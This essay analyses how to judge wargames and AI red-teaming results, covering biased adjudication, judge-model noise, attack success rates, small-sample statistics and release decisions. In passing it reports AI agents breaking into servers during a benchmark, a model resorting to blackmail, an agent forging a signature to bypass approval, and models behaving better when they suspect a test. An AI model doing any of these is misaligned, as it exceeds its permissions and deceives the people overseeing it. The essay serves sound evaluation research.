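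| Terrorists could not shoot down a Blue transport aircraft | Nobody could interrupt the computer that was processing Blue's deployment |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | The commander whom Van Riper was playing would not have done so |
| Red's troops on two of four islands had to surrender | Blue could not gather enough forces to attack all four |

Some of these reasons are disputed. Zenko says neither side could attack at night, but Van Riper quotes a message in which the controllers let Blue start combat on land but forbade Red to do so. Van Riper also insists that his character's official profile included a willingness to use chemical weapons. When Red asked again, the controllers said instead that Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise. The U.S. Naval Institute gives another reason, that the attack would have meant targeting the live American troops.

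Van Riper said that on 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Blue's success in that raid is not evidence of whether it could find an enemy leader.

Some doubtful rulings came from the staff's assumptions about Red rather than from pressure to finish. Staff working on Blue's attacks on Red's communications assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Red had planned to use couriers, and the staff changed their minds only after detailed briefings. Downes-Martin describes this problem, in which adjudicators sincerely believe something about the enemy and rule as if it were true.

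Senior officers denied at the time that anyone had rigged the exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls it the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. Yet Zenko found that the same report concedes that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Zenko also warns that the popular version comes mostly from Van Riper, a known sceptic of the concepts who set out to discredit them. But the command had no motive to invent its admission. Red's first strike also remains useful evidence of a weakness, because an expert had checked it and the result held after a software error was corrected.

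### One die roll, two outcomes

Epstein, whose consultancy designs wargames, measured how much AI adjudicators differ when nobody is pressuring them, something neither case can show. The test used nine games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripted players took the parts of the lab, investigators, a regulator and others. Each game had 42 actions, for a total of 378.

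For each action, the player stated a probability of success and listed points for and against. The adjudicator then set a difficulty and a modifier. The action succeeded if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus the modifier was at least as high as the difficulty. Under the rigid rules, a stated probability of *p* per cent gave a difficulty of (100 − *p*)/5 + 1, rounded to a whole number. The modifier was the number of points for minus the number against, limited to between −3 and +3, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

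Suppose a player claims a 60% chance of success, which sets the difficulty at 9 on a 20-sided die. The rules add a modifier of 2, so a roll of 10 totals 12 and the action succeeds. Epstein gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same action and roll and let it judge freely. It set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed. The player's chance of success was 70% under the rules, since any roll of 7 or more would succeed, and 45% under Gemini's ruling. The two rulings differ on rolls from 7 to 11, a quarter of all possible rolls.

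Epstein replayed all 378 actions with the original rolls under semi-rigid adjudication, free adjudication and a panel of four models from different developers. The players followed a script, so a new ruling could not change what they did next. Any change in an outcome therefore came from the adjudicator.

Some of those changes would happen even if the same judge ruled twice. To measure this, Epstein had two models rule on everything again. The share of outcomes that changed is each judge's noise floor.

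| Judge model | Noise floor, semi-rigid (%) | Noise floor, free (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 13.5 |

Both judges had the same information under both methods, so the difference comes from letting them set the difficulty without a rule to start from. Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than the noise floor, and nine games are too few to be sure even of that. An organiser who wants consistent rulings should therefore consider the method before the model.

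### What a total can hide

Comparing each adjudicator with the rigid rules revealed something Epstein had not predicted. The rules passed 271 of the 378 actions.

| Adjudicator | Outcomes that differed from the rules | Net change in passes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 19 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 18 | +8 |
| Opus 5, free | 47 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 44 | −20 |
| Panel of four | 40 | +8 |

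The panel turned 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, so it changed 40 outcomes but raised the number of passes by only 8. Someone checking the pass rate for bias would have seen it rise from 72% to 74% and probably concluded that the adjudicator made no difference. In other cases, the changes cancelled out less completely. Gemini, judging freely, lowered the pass rate to 66%, which an auditor might well notice.

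When a finding is an average over hundreds of rulings, many of the errors cancel, but a single changed ruling can reverse a finding that depends on one event. Epstein traced the exercise's four published findings to the rulings behind them. The finding that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents rested on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games under every adjudicator, and in eight when Gemini judged freely a second time. The finding that the next generation of agents would take up its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings. It appeared in six games under the rules and in all nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it appeared changed every time a judge ruled again.

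Epstein hypothesizes that findings based on few rulings are generally fragile. One of the other findings is a partial exception, since it rested on just 11 rulings yet appeared in seven or eight games no matter who adjudicated. The number of rulings is a good first check, but a finding is also safer if the decisive rulings were not close.

Rulings on which the panel's members disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rules than rulings on which they nearly agreed. Panel members could also report being unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their lowest stated confidence was 56%. Organisers therefore can't rely on judge models to identify their own doubtful rulings, at least with prompts like these.

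Epstein measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were correct. No human experts ruled on the same actions, so nobody knows which adjudicator was right when two disagreed. The rigid rules are perfectly stable, but they start from the player's own estimate. A player who claims a 90% chance of success faces a difficulty of 3, while a player who gives a lower estimate for the same plan might face a 9. A judge model that ignores an inflated estimate may rule better and still look less consistent.

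Epstein also has not tested ordinary rubric grading, in which a judge scores a model's answers without dice. Free grading may be just as unstable there, but the only reason to think so is that the two tasks are similar. The evidence comes from one exercise and two repeated judges, and Epstein's business could gain if more people adopted wargaming methods. Another team could easily repeat the test by having the same judge grade any set of answers twice.

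### When attack success rates can be compared

AI red-teaming reports usually present the adjudicator's decisions as an attack success rate. Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. If one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, those rates describe only the attempts that were made. The claim that the first method is better, or that a model which resists more attacks is safer, also covers attacks nobody has run.

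Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug and 40% on the old one survive three years. Doctors would dismiss the comparison between the drugs if the new drug's figure covered only two years, however many patients took part. They think red-teamers often make the equivalent mistake, and set two conditions for avoiding it.

The first condition is that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity. To check this, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers had and in what proportions, and what the attackers could do. In a role-played exercise, this last item includes the roles and instructions the testers gave the model.

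One easily overlooked difference between studies is how many times they try each harmful request. Some try it once, while others try it many times and count the best response. Suppose an attack works on 2% of single attempts. If every request has the same 2% chance each time, about 64% of requests will have succeeded at least once after fifty attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). But if 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, the figure stays at 2%. Two models with the same success rate on single attempts can therefore pose very different risks when someone keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own test that raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, changed how success was spread across requests much more than it changed the average.

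The second condition is that the measurements are valid, that is, the judge's verdicts match the definition of harm closely enough. A judge's mistakes can shrink or reverse the difference between two models, even when the same judge scores both. If 2% of model A's answers and 6% of model B's are harmful, a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones will report 11.4% for A and 14.2% for B, so a threefold difference looks minor. If the judge wrongly flags only 5% of B's harmless answers, perhaps because B refuses more briefly and repeats fewer alarming words, B's reported rate falls to 9.5%, and B wrongly looks safer than A.

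A consistent judge is not enough either, because it can be applying a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that counting every answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as harmful would be perfectly precise but have nothing to do with safety. A more realistic problem is that most studies of this kind treat refusal as safe and compliance as unsafe, so an agent that refuses to help with a forgery and then forges the document anyway would score well.

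Epstein's result is another reason for caution, because two equal, valid success rates may reflect different successful attacks. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know which attacks succeeded, and a judge with a high noise floor can't reliably identify them.

### What an adjudication record should contain

Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation publish an adjudication statement. It would give the method, how far the judge may depart from the rubric, the exact judge model and its settings, and the full rubric. It would also report how often a second judge disagrees, the noise floor, how much of the final score depends on the judge, and how many rulings each main conclusion rests on. If humans checked the rulings, it would say how many they examined and how often they disagreed. These demands are reasonable, and most require little beyond running the judge a second time.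 Details are easily lost, though. In their own statement, Epstein admits that nobody recorded the judges' exact versions or settings and that no human had yet checked the rulings.

The human check deserves more weight than the other items in the list because it alone provides evidence about whether the rulings were right. The people doing it should not see the judge's verdict first. Discussion among experts can shift their scores, as it did in RAND's biological-attack exercise, so a record should include the scores from before and after discussion.

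For an attack success rate, the record should also include the number of attempts per request, how the testers chose which response to count, and the judge's error rates on each model. The responses should be available to a trusted reviewer even if they are too dangerous to publish. Otherwise nobody can regrade them later with a better judge or a better definition of harm.

When an adjudicator settles moves during play, the record should link each ruling to the assumptions behind it and to what the players did next. Downes-Martin's rule about recording changes during play should cover rulings too, so that an overruled result stays in the record. In Millennium Challenge, one entry would have recorded that Red's attack had sunk much of the fleet, and the next that Kernan had restored the ships because the live landing could not be delayed.

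## Repeating the exercise and weighing a few results

A full record lets a reader check what happened in one exercise, but not whether it would happen again. Somebody has to repeat the exercise to find that out, and what they learn depends on which parts of it they change.

If organisers rerun the same set-up with the same players, any difference between runs comes from chance, such as the dice, the randomness in a model's answers or a player's mood that day. Strictly, only language models can be rerun this way, because people remember the last game and learn from it. Organisers can also keep the scenario and rules but bring in new players or a different model. If the results then vary much more than they did between reruns, they depend on who played. To test the scenario and rules, another team has to start from the original question and build its own exercise. Rerunning the first team's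 published code may reveal mistakes in how that team ran the exercise, but it doesn't test the design because it uses the same scenario and rules.

| What changes | Error this can expose | Error this leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance | The result was luck | The result depends on these players, this scenario or these rules |
| The players or the model | The result depends on who played | The scenario, rules or adjudication are faulty |
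| The whole design, by another team | The result depends on the first team's choices | Both teams share a false assumption or bad data |

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) gives an example of bad data that two teams could easily have shared. Before the US Air Force sent the AIM-9J air-to-air missile to Vietnam, its classified tests projected a hit rate of 92%. Analysis after the war put the actual rate at 13%. Two teams that trusted the tests could have built quite different games and still reached the same wrong result.

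### Twenty-four games about Taiwan

Cancian and colleagues' own project is a good example of what repetition adds. They built a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, and ran it 24 times. Written rules and dice settled most outcomes, and a typical run covered about three weeks of fighting.

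They ran their base scenario, which used the assumptions they thought most likely, three times. China lost decisively in two runs, and the third ended in a stalemate that was going against China. The United States lost 168 aircraft in one run and 372 in another. In one run, the Chinese team never attacked the bases in Japan. Three runs were enough to suggest that China would probably fail under these assumptions, but not to give a useful estimate of American losses.

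The other 21 runs changed the assumptions. Most made things harder for the defenders, for instance by assuming that a long-range American missile could not hit ships at sea. Many of these ended in stalemate. China won outright only in two extreme scenarios, which the team ran once each. In one, Taiwan fought alone. In the other, the United States could not use its bases in Japan and China could neutralise American bombers.

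One of the 24 runs would have been badly misleading by itself. The Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Other Chinese players chose different strategies and did much better. Cancian and colleagues compare new players to genetic mutation. A game's designers tend to settle on the strategies they believe are best, while outsiders try different ones. Most of these turn out worse, but a few are improvements.

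Players can also change how violent a game becomes. *Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes a later series of 26 games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. According to the 2025 transcript of CSIS's *Report Launch*, five of these games let the players decide how far to escalate. Some became very violent, while in others the players found a way out. Someone who ran only one of these five games could have taken either outcome as typical of a blockade.

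Even 24 runs cover very little of what might matter. The invasion project identified 25 uncertain assumptions, which give about 33.5 million combinations (2²⁵) even if each has only two possible values. Many runs also changed several assumptions at once, and the players changed too. Cancian and colleagues describe two runs that differed only in how competent Taiwan's army was. In one, the players fired their missiles as fast as they could, and in the other they saved them. This doesn't show that the army's competence affected how quickly the missiles ran out. The researchers warn that the numbers from their games are not "statistically significant projections". Their ranking of which assumptions matter most is therefore expert judgement informed by play, which is still useful.

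The runs could be better documented. The text first counts 19 pessimistic runs, later counts 18, and lists outcomes for only 15. The executive summary says the same rules applied throughout, but a later chapter mentions slight changes after players pointed out errors. A table with one row for each run, listing its assumptions, rule changes and outcome, would have settled these questions.

A wrong rule would be more serious, because it affects every run that uses it. In the base rules, about 7% of supersonic anti-ship missiles hit their target. Historically, about 27% of anti-ship missiles have hit ships that were on alert and defended themselves. Cancian and colleagues thought one of the figures behind their estimate looked optimistic, so they raised the hit rate to 25% in some runs. This hurt China most, because it had more ships exposed. They would not have learned this from rerunning the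 base scenario, however many times they repeated it.

Public accounts of the Pentagon's classified games suggest that China does much better in them than in the CSIS games. Cancian and colleagues offer several reasons, which they call informed guesses. Some of the Pentagon games are designed to find weaknesses in American plans, not to show the most likely war. Some cover only the first few days, when the defenders are weakest. In many, umpires decide outcomes by judgement. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check them, and the CSIS team has an interest in defending its own design.

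A review of twelve Taiwan wargames published by CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank, also found that outcomes varied widely. The three games before 2018 tended to favour Taiwan and its allies. The seven between 2018 and February 2022 produced one victory for them, four defeats and two stalemates. The two after Russia invaded Ukraine favoured them again, which the review links to early lessons from that war. China's forces also grew over the period, so designers' changing expectations can't explain all of the variation. But a reader who saw only one team's series would probably be too confident in its results.

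### Forty-three games from memory

Repeating an exercise is much less informative when the organisers don't record each run in the same way. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments and technology companies racing to build very advanced AI. They invent their own policies, and a facilitator decides what the policies achieve, sometimes using dice.

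Three facilitators ran the 43 games. They were encouraged to fill in a form after each one but did so for only 17. For the study, they reviewed their own forms and separately listed the lessons they had learned, then sorted the lessons into groups in a session led by a colleague who was not a facilitator. This was a sensible way to collect their impressions, but most of the evidence was what three people remembered about games played up to four years earlier.

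The most striking finding is that no team delayed releasing the most advanced kind of AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is probably one of the more reliable findings, because people are more likely to remember correctly that something never happened than how often it did. The paper also says that decisions to pause development before AI reached that level often prevented catastrophe. That can be true as well, since pausing development early is different from delaying a finished system, but a reader would need a record of each game to know how often teams paused and what happened next.

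The facilitators' agreement adds little, because they shared lessons between games, helped design the game and wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Many of the players also had similar backgrounds. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk.

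Some of the lessons also repeat what the designers put into the game. They built it so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and then reported that in most games companies moved faster than governments could respond. They also deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, although events later turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. Running such a game 43 times shows how players cope with these conditions, but it doesn't show that real companies will outpace real governments.

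CSIS's 24 games are therefore better evidence about their subject than Intelligence Rising's 43 are about AI. Most of the CSIS outcomes came from written rules, and the team varied its assumptions to see how they affected the results. The comparison is a little unfair, since Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build and run their own games about the future of AI, so that everyone can compare the lessons. Games from other teams would be more informative than another 43 from the same team.

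### When a model gives different advice each time

A program can send a language model the same briefing hundreds of times, which should make an exercise easy to repeat, but the answers may differ. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) presented five models with a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked what the American president should do. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now long out of date. Each model answered the same briefing 20 times in its own words, and the researchers repeated this 20 times.

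The researchers scored every pair of answers from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they first tested texts they had deliberately altered. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. All five models' answers varied much more than rewording could explain. Some pairs recommended courses of action with little or nothing in common.

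The researchers then set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and reworded the briefing without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could alter the advice more than the randomness had. Organisers should therefore vary the wording of a briefing as well as repeat it. An organiser who only reran one briefing at temperature zero would get nearly the same advice each time and might conclude that the model had a settled view, even though a slightly different briefing could have produced different advice.

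The study does not show whether current models are as inconsistent. Its score also measures how much answers differ in meaning, not how important the differences are. Two answers could differ greatly in detail while both advising the president to avoid war. If a judge model scores the answers, random variation in its scoring adds differences unrelated to the model being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* also raises doubts about reproducibility. A developer can reduce these doubts by publishing the exact model version, its settings and every wording it tried.

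### What a small sample allows

If testers run an exercise 12 times and the model never does anything harmful, the true rate of harmful behaviour could still be quite high. If the runs are independent and the model misbehaves with probability *p* in each, its chance of getting through all 12 without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹². This chance is 5% when *p* is about 22%, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians call 22% the one-sided 95% upper limit. Twelve clean runs can't reasonably rule out a rate of 22%, though they don't show that the true rate is probably near it.

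For larger samples, dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the limit. With 100 clean runs, the limit is about 3%. If the facilitators of Intelligence Rising are right that no team delayed a release in 43 games, the limit is about 7%. If they had only the 17 games with forms as evidence, it would be about 16%.

A similar calculation works for mixed results. In Payne's simulated crises, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. An exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 76% to 99.9%. If the true rate were 76%, the chance of nuclear use in 20 or more of 21 games would be only about 2.5%. If it were 99.9%, the chance of even one game without nuclear use would be similarly small.

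The interval accounts only for sampling error, the difference between the results of these 21 games and those of a very large number of games of exactly the same kind. It doesn't account for how the results might change with other models, or with rules that did not reward escalation. It is also rather rough, because it treats games with different models and crises as 21 random draws from a single pool.

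Running the same prompt more times narrows the confidence interval for that prompt but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different one. If Anthropic's researchers had run Llama 4 Maverick thousands of times on the original blackmail prompt, they would have measured a rate near zero very precisely but missed the 12% rate that followed a small addition to the prompt.

How organisers divide their runs among scenarios can therefore matter more than how many runs they do. Suppose a model's rate of harmful behaviour in a scenario is typically about 20 percentage points above or below its average across scenarios. A thousand runs of one randomly chosen scenario would measure the rate in that scenario to within a few points, but would typically miss the average by about 20. Splitting the thousand runs evenly among 20 randomly chosen scenarios would typically bring the estimate to within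 5 points of the average.

### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

Readers can reasonably rule out failure rates above the upper limit. To judge how much more confident to be that a system is safe, they also need to know how often the test would catch a dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to work out how much their confidence should increase.

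Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial elicits harm from a dangerous system, and *q*₀ the chance that one trial elicits harm from an acceptable system. An acceptable system may still fail occasionally, so *q*₀ need not be zero. A dangerous system gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − *q*₁, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ. For an acceptable system, the probability is (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a clean result:

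[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Readers multiply this ratio by their pre-test odds that the system is dangerous. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a dangerous model would respond harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. The dangerous model would then be (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to get through the whole list without a harmful response. Someone who thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable should lower the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 44%. A developer could truthfully announce that the model had passed all 520 tests, but this would be only weak evidence that the model is acceptable.

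Kaur contrasts this with a campaign in which an expert keeps adapting the attack to the model's replies. Kaur assumes the campaign would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. Providing as much evidence would take roughly 4,400 of the prompts in the first example. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, so they don't show that real campaigns are this good.

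A test can have a high attack success rate and still be uninformative. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, the ratio is 1, and a failed campaign gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than the single failed campaign above.

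The same formula applies to the hospital example. With a duty pharmacist available, the reckless agent forged the signature in 75% of runs and the conscientious one in 3%. A single run without a forgery would give a ratio of 0.25/0.97, or about 0.26, and a single run with one would give 0.75/0.03, or 25.

In practice, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are hard to estimate. To estimate *q*₁, testers can try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the tests detect the ability. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

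Evaluation awareness can also make *q*₁ lower than testers think. Suppose a dangerous model would fail 90% of campaigns if it suspected nothing, but it suspects a test half the time and then behaves perfectly. It would fail only 45% of campaigns. If nothing changes for the acceptable model, the ratio for one clean campaign rises from 0.11 to 0.61. Testers who had measured *q*₁ on a less suspicious model would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence from a clean campaign.

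### When a clean result outweighs a failure

It seems natural to assume that one failure always counts for more than a clean record. Kaur shows that this depends on how common failures are. The probability of exactly one failure in *n* trials is *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. When we divide the probability for a dangerous system by the probability for an acceptable one, the *n* in front cancels, and the likelihood ratio for one failure is:

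(*q*₁/*q*₀) × [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

The table shows the results of both formulas for 520 independent prompts, where an acceptable system fails half as often as a dangerous one. Ratios below 1 suggest the system is acceptable, and ratios above 1 suggest it is dangerous.

| Failure rate of a dangerous system | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
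| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If a dangerous system fails once in 100 prompts, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, while an acceptable one would fail between two and three times. A clean result is then strong evidence that the tested system is acceptable, and even a single failure supports that conclusion. When failures are much rarer, almost any system will pass, so a clean result means very little, and one failure nearly doubles the odds that the system is dangerous.

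A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about one failure in 750 prompts. Because the dangerous system fails twice as often in these examples, one failure gives about twice the ratio of a clean result. At the balance point, the ratios are about 1.41 and 0.71, so a failure raises the odds by the same factor as a clean result lowers them. If the ratio for a clean result is below 0.71, the clean result is the stronger evidence.

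This comparison is about how often a system fails. One reproducible failure still refutes the claim that it never fails, however many clean results came before.

The rarer a harm is, the more prompts testers need, and the number soon becomes impractical. For a clean result to cut the odds that a model is dangerous tenfold, testers would need 458 prompts if a dangerous model fails on one prompt in 100, about 4,600 if it fails on one in 1,000, and about 46,000 if it fails on one in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur reasonably concludes that such sets can provide good evidence about common harms but not about rare, catastrophic ones. For those, a test that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply would help more than a longer list of prompts.

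### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but trials often aren't. Many test sets consist of a few basic requests, each with a family of variations, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With families of 25 and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

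This correction is rough, but it can make a big difference. In the first row of the table, the ratio after no failures would rise from 0.07 to about 0.46. The ratio after one failure would rise from 0.15 to about 0.93, which is almost no evidence either way. For rarer harms, a single failure counts as much as before, but several related failures count for much less. At a rate of one in 1,000, five independent failures in 520 prompts would multiply the odds of danger by about 25. If all five came from versions of one request that always succeed or fail together, they would count as one failure and could at most double the odds.

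Readers also need to know what the testers counted as a trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. The testers used 328 harmful prompts and judged the model's response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. That is about 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But they had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. That figure would matter most to users, who receive single responses.

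It is especially easy to miscount trials in role-played red-teaming, where an attacker may keep up one story for hours. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If none of the messages succeeded, someone who counted each as a separate trial would report a 95% upper confidence limit of 3% on the success rate per message. At the same confidence level, one clean campaign rules out only a success rate above 95% for such campaigns. To bring that limit down to 22%, the organisers would need twelve clean, independent campaigns.

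## Using the findings in a deployment decision

A company that receives a red-teaming report on its model can fix the model, test it again, restrict who may use it, delay it or release it. These steps need different amounts of evidence. One well-documented failure can justify a fix, because a fix is usually easy to make and undo. A single exercise is rarely enough to justify a release, which exposes people outside the company to risk and may be hard to reverse.

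| Step | Finding that can justify it | How the step can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | A failure that testers can reproduce | It blocks only the wording they tried |
| Further test | A surprising result, or a clean one from a weak test | No possible result would change the decision |
| Restriction | A failure that depends on certain users or tools | The risky users still have access |
| Delay | A serious failure with no fix, or too little evidence of safety | Nobody uses the time to gather evidence |
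| Release | Clean results from tests that would probably have caught a danger, plus other evidence | The tests left out the situation that matters |

### What failures and clean results can do

A reproduced failure shows that the tested version has a weakness and gives engineers something to work on. Testers should first repeat the attack with the same settings and have a person check the response, in case a judge model made a mistake. The developer can then run the attack with and without the fix, and give the testers time to look for a way around it. In the DALL-E case, a filter that blocked only the innocent lookalikes the red team had already used would probably have failed against the next one.

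A clean result gives engineers nothing to fix, and it lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only to the extent that the test would have caught a dangerous model. That depends partly on the test's wording. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gave models the same strategic facts with and without a statement that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether models act as people intend. Every model was less warlike with the statement. The models gave less weight to strategic benefits, but the evidence that they cared more about civilians was mixed. The paper does not call this deception, and it recommends varying whether the model knows the test's purpose, like any other test condition. A clean result should therefore count for less if the test announced its purpose.

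After a developer changes a model to fix a failure, that failure no longer proves that the weakness exists, but the earlier clean results no longer fully apply either. A company that discards the failure and keeps the clean results treats its evidence inconsistently.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, or odds of 0.25. The model then gets through a list of 520 harmful prompts without a failure. In Kaur's illustration, this result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so the odds fall to about 0.19 and the chance of danger to about 16%. If the model instead withstands an expert campaign, a result with a ratio of 0.11, the odds fall to about 0.028 and the chance to about 3%.

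Whether 3% or 16% is low enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance of danger after testing, and let releasing a dangerous model be *C* times as costly as delaying an acceptable one. The expected cost of releasing is *pC*, and the expected cost of delaying is 1 − *p*. Releasing is the cheaper choice when *pC* < 1 − *p*, which means:

*p* < 1/(1 + *C*)

If a wrongful release is 20 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the company should release the model only when the probability that release is wrong is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should release the model after the expert campaign but not after the list of prompts.

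The answer also depends on what the company believed before the test.

| Chance of danger before testing | After the clean list of prompts | After the clean expert campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 16% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 34% | 6.9% |

With the limit at 4.8%, a clean run through the prompts can change the decision only if the company's starting figure was between 4.8% and about 6.1%. Below that range, the company would have released the model anyway, and above it, the model still fails to qualify. A clean expert campaign can change the decision for any starting figure between 4.8% and about 31%. A company can do this calculation before paying for a test, and skip the test if no likely result would change the decision.

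The relative harm of the two mistakes matters just as much. If a wrongful release were only five times as bad as a wrongful delay, the limit would be about 17%, and the clean list of prompts would be just enough for a company that started at 20%. If it were 100 times as bad, the limit would be about 1%, and even the expert campaign would not be enough. Two directors can therefore accept every number in a report and still disagree about the release because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

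Restricting a release reduces both its potential harm and its benefits. Suppose that admitting only vetted users cuts the harm from a wrongful release from 20 to 5. If restriction kept all the benefits, the limit would rise to 17%, and the model with a 16% chance of danger would meet it. If it keeps only half of them, restricted release is better than delay only when 5*p* < 0.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 9%.

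The calculation's weak points are its inputs. The 20% is a judgement, and testers seldom measure how often their method catches a dangerous model. Evaluation awareness could raise the expert campaign's ratio to 0.61, as in the earlier example. The chance of danger would then be about 13%, and the company should delay. A second clean campaign would help much less than the formula suggests if the second team used the same scenario and had the same blind spots. The formula also leaves out the benefit of using a delay to run a better test.

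The calculation is still useful because it makes people state their assumptions. If a company says that a clean exercise justified a release, an outsider can ask what chance of danger and what losses would make that true.

### Checking games against other evidence

Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* treats games, analysis and field exercises as parts of one cycle of research, because each covers something the others miss. An analyst can calculate how far a missile will fly but not whether a commander will dare to fire it. A game can reveal the commander's reasons, although the missile is imaginary. A field exercise shows whether a tired crew can launch a real one. Real events then test all three. In Vietnam, the AIM-9J missile hit far less often than its trials had predicted.

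A finding from a role-played exercise should lead to further investigation by another method. The developer can do large runs of fixed tests, study the model's internal activity, use the model for limited real work while people watch closely, or examine incidents. If a model forges a signature in an invented hospital, for example, the developer can search the records of real use for cases where the model bypassed an approval step.

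Field evidence cannot replace role-played tests. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said that simulated high-stakes tests are likely to catch behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary testing with real users. It added that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. Both are good reasons to give an important question to a second team.

### What developers and regulators ask for

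OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. An internal safety advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model.

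OpenAI asks for different evidence at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Teams of its strongest models act as a red team and try to break out. Before employees use a model on real work, the company tests for particular failures, such as evading safety limits, and replays records of past work with its coding assistant, Codex. Before a public release, it adds automated attacks and more safety tests, and reviews the alerts from its staff's use of the model. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

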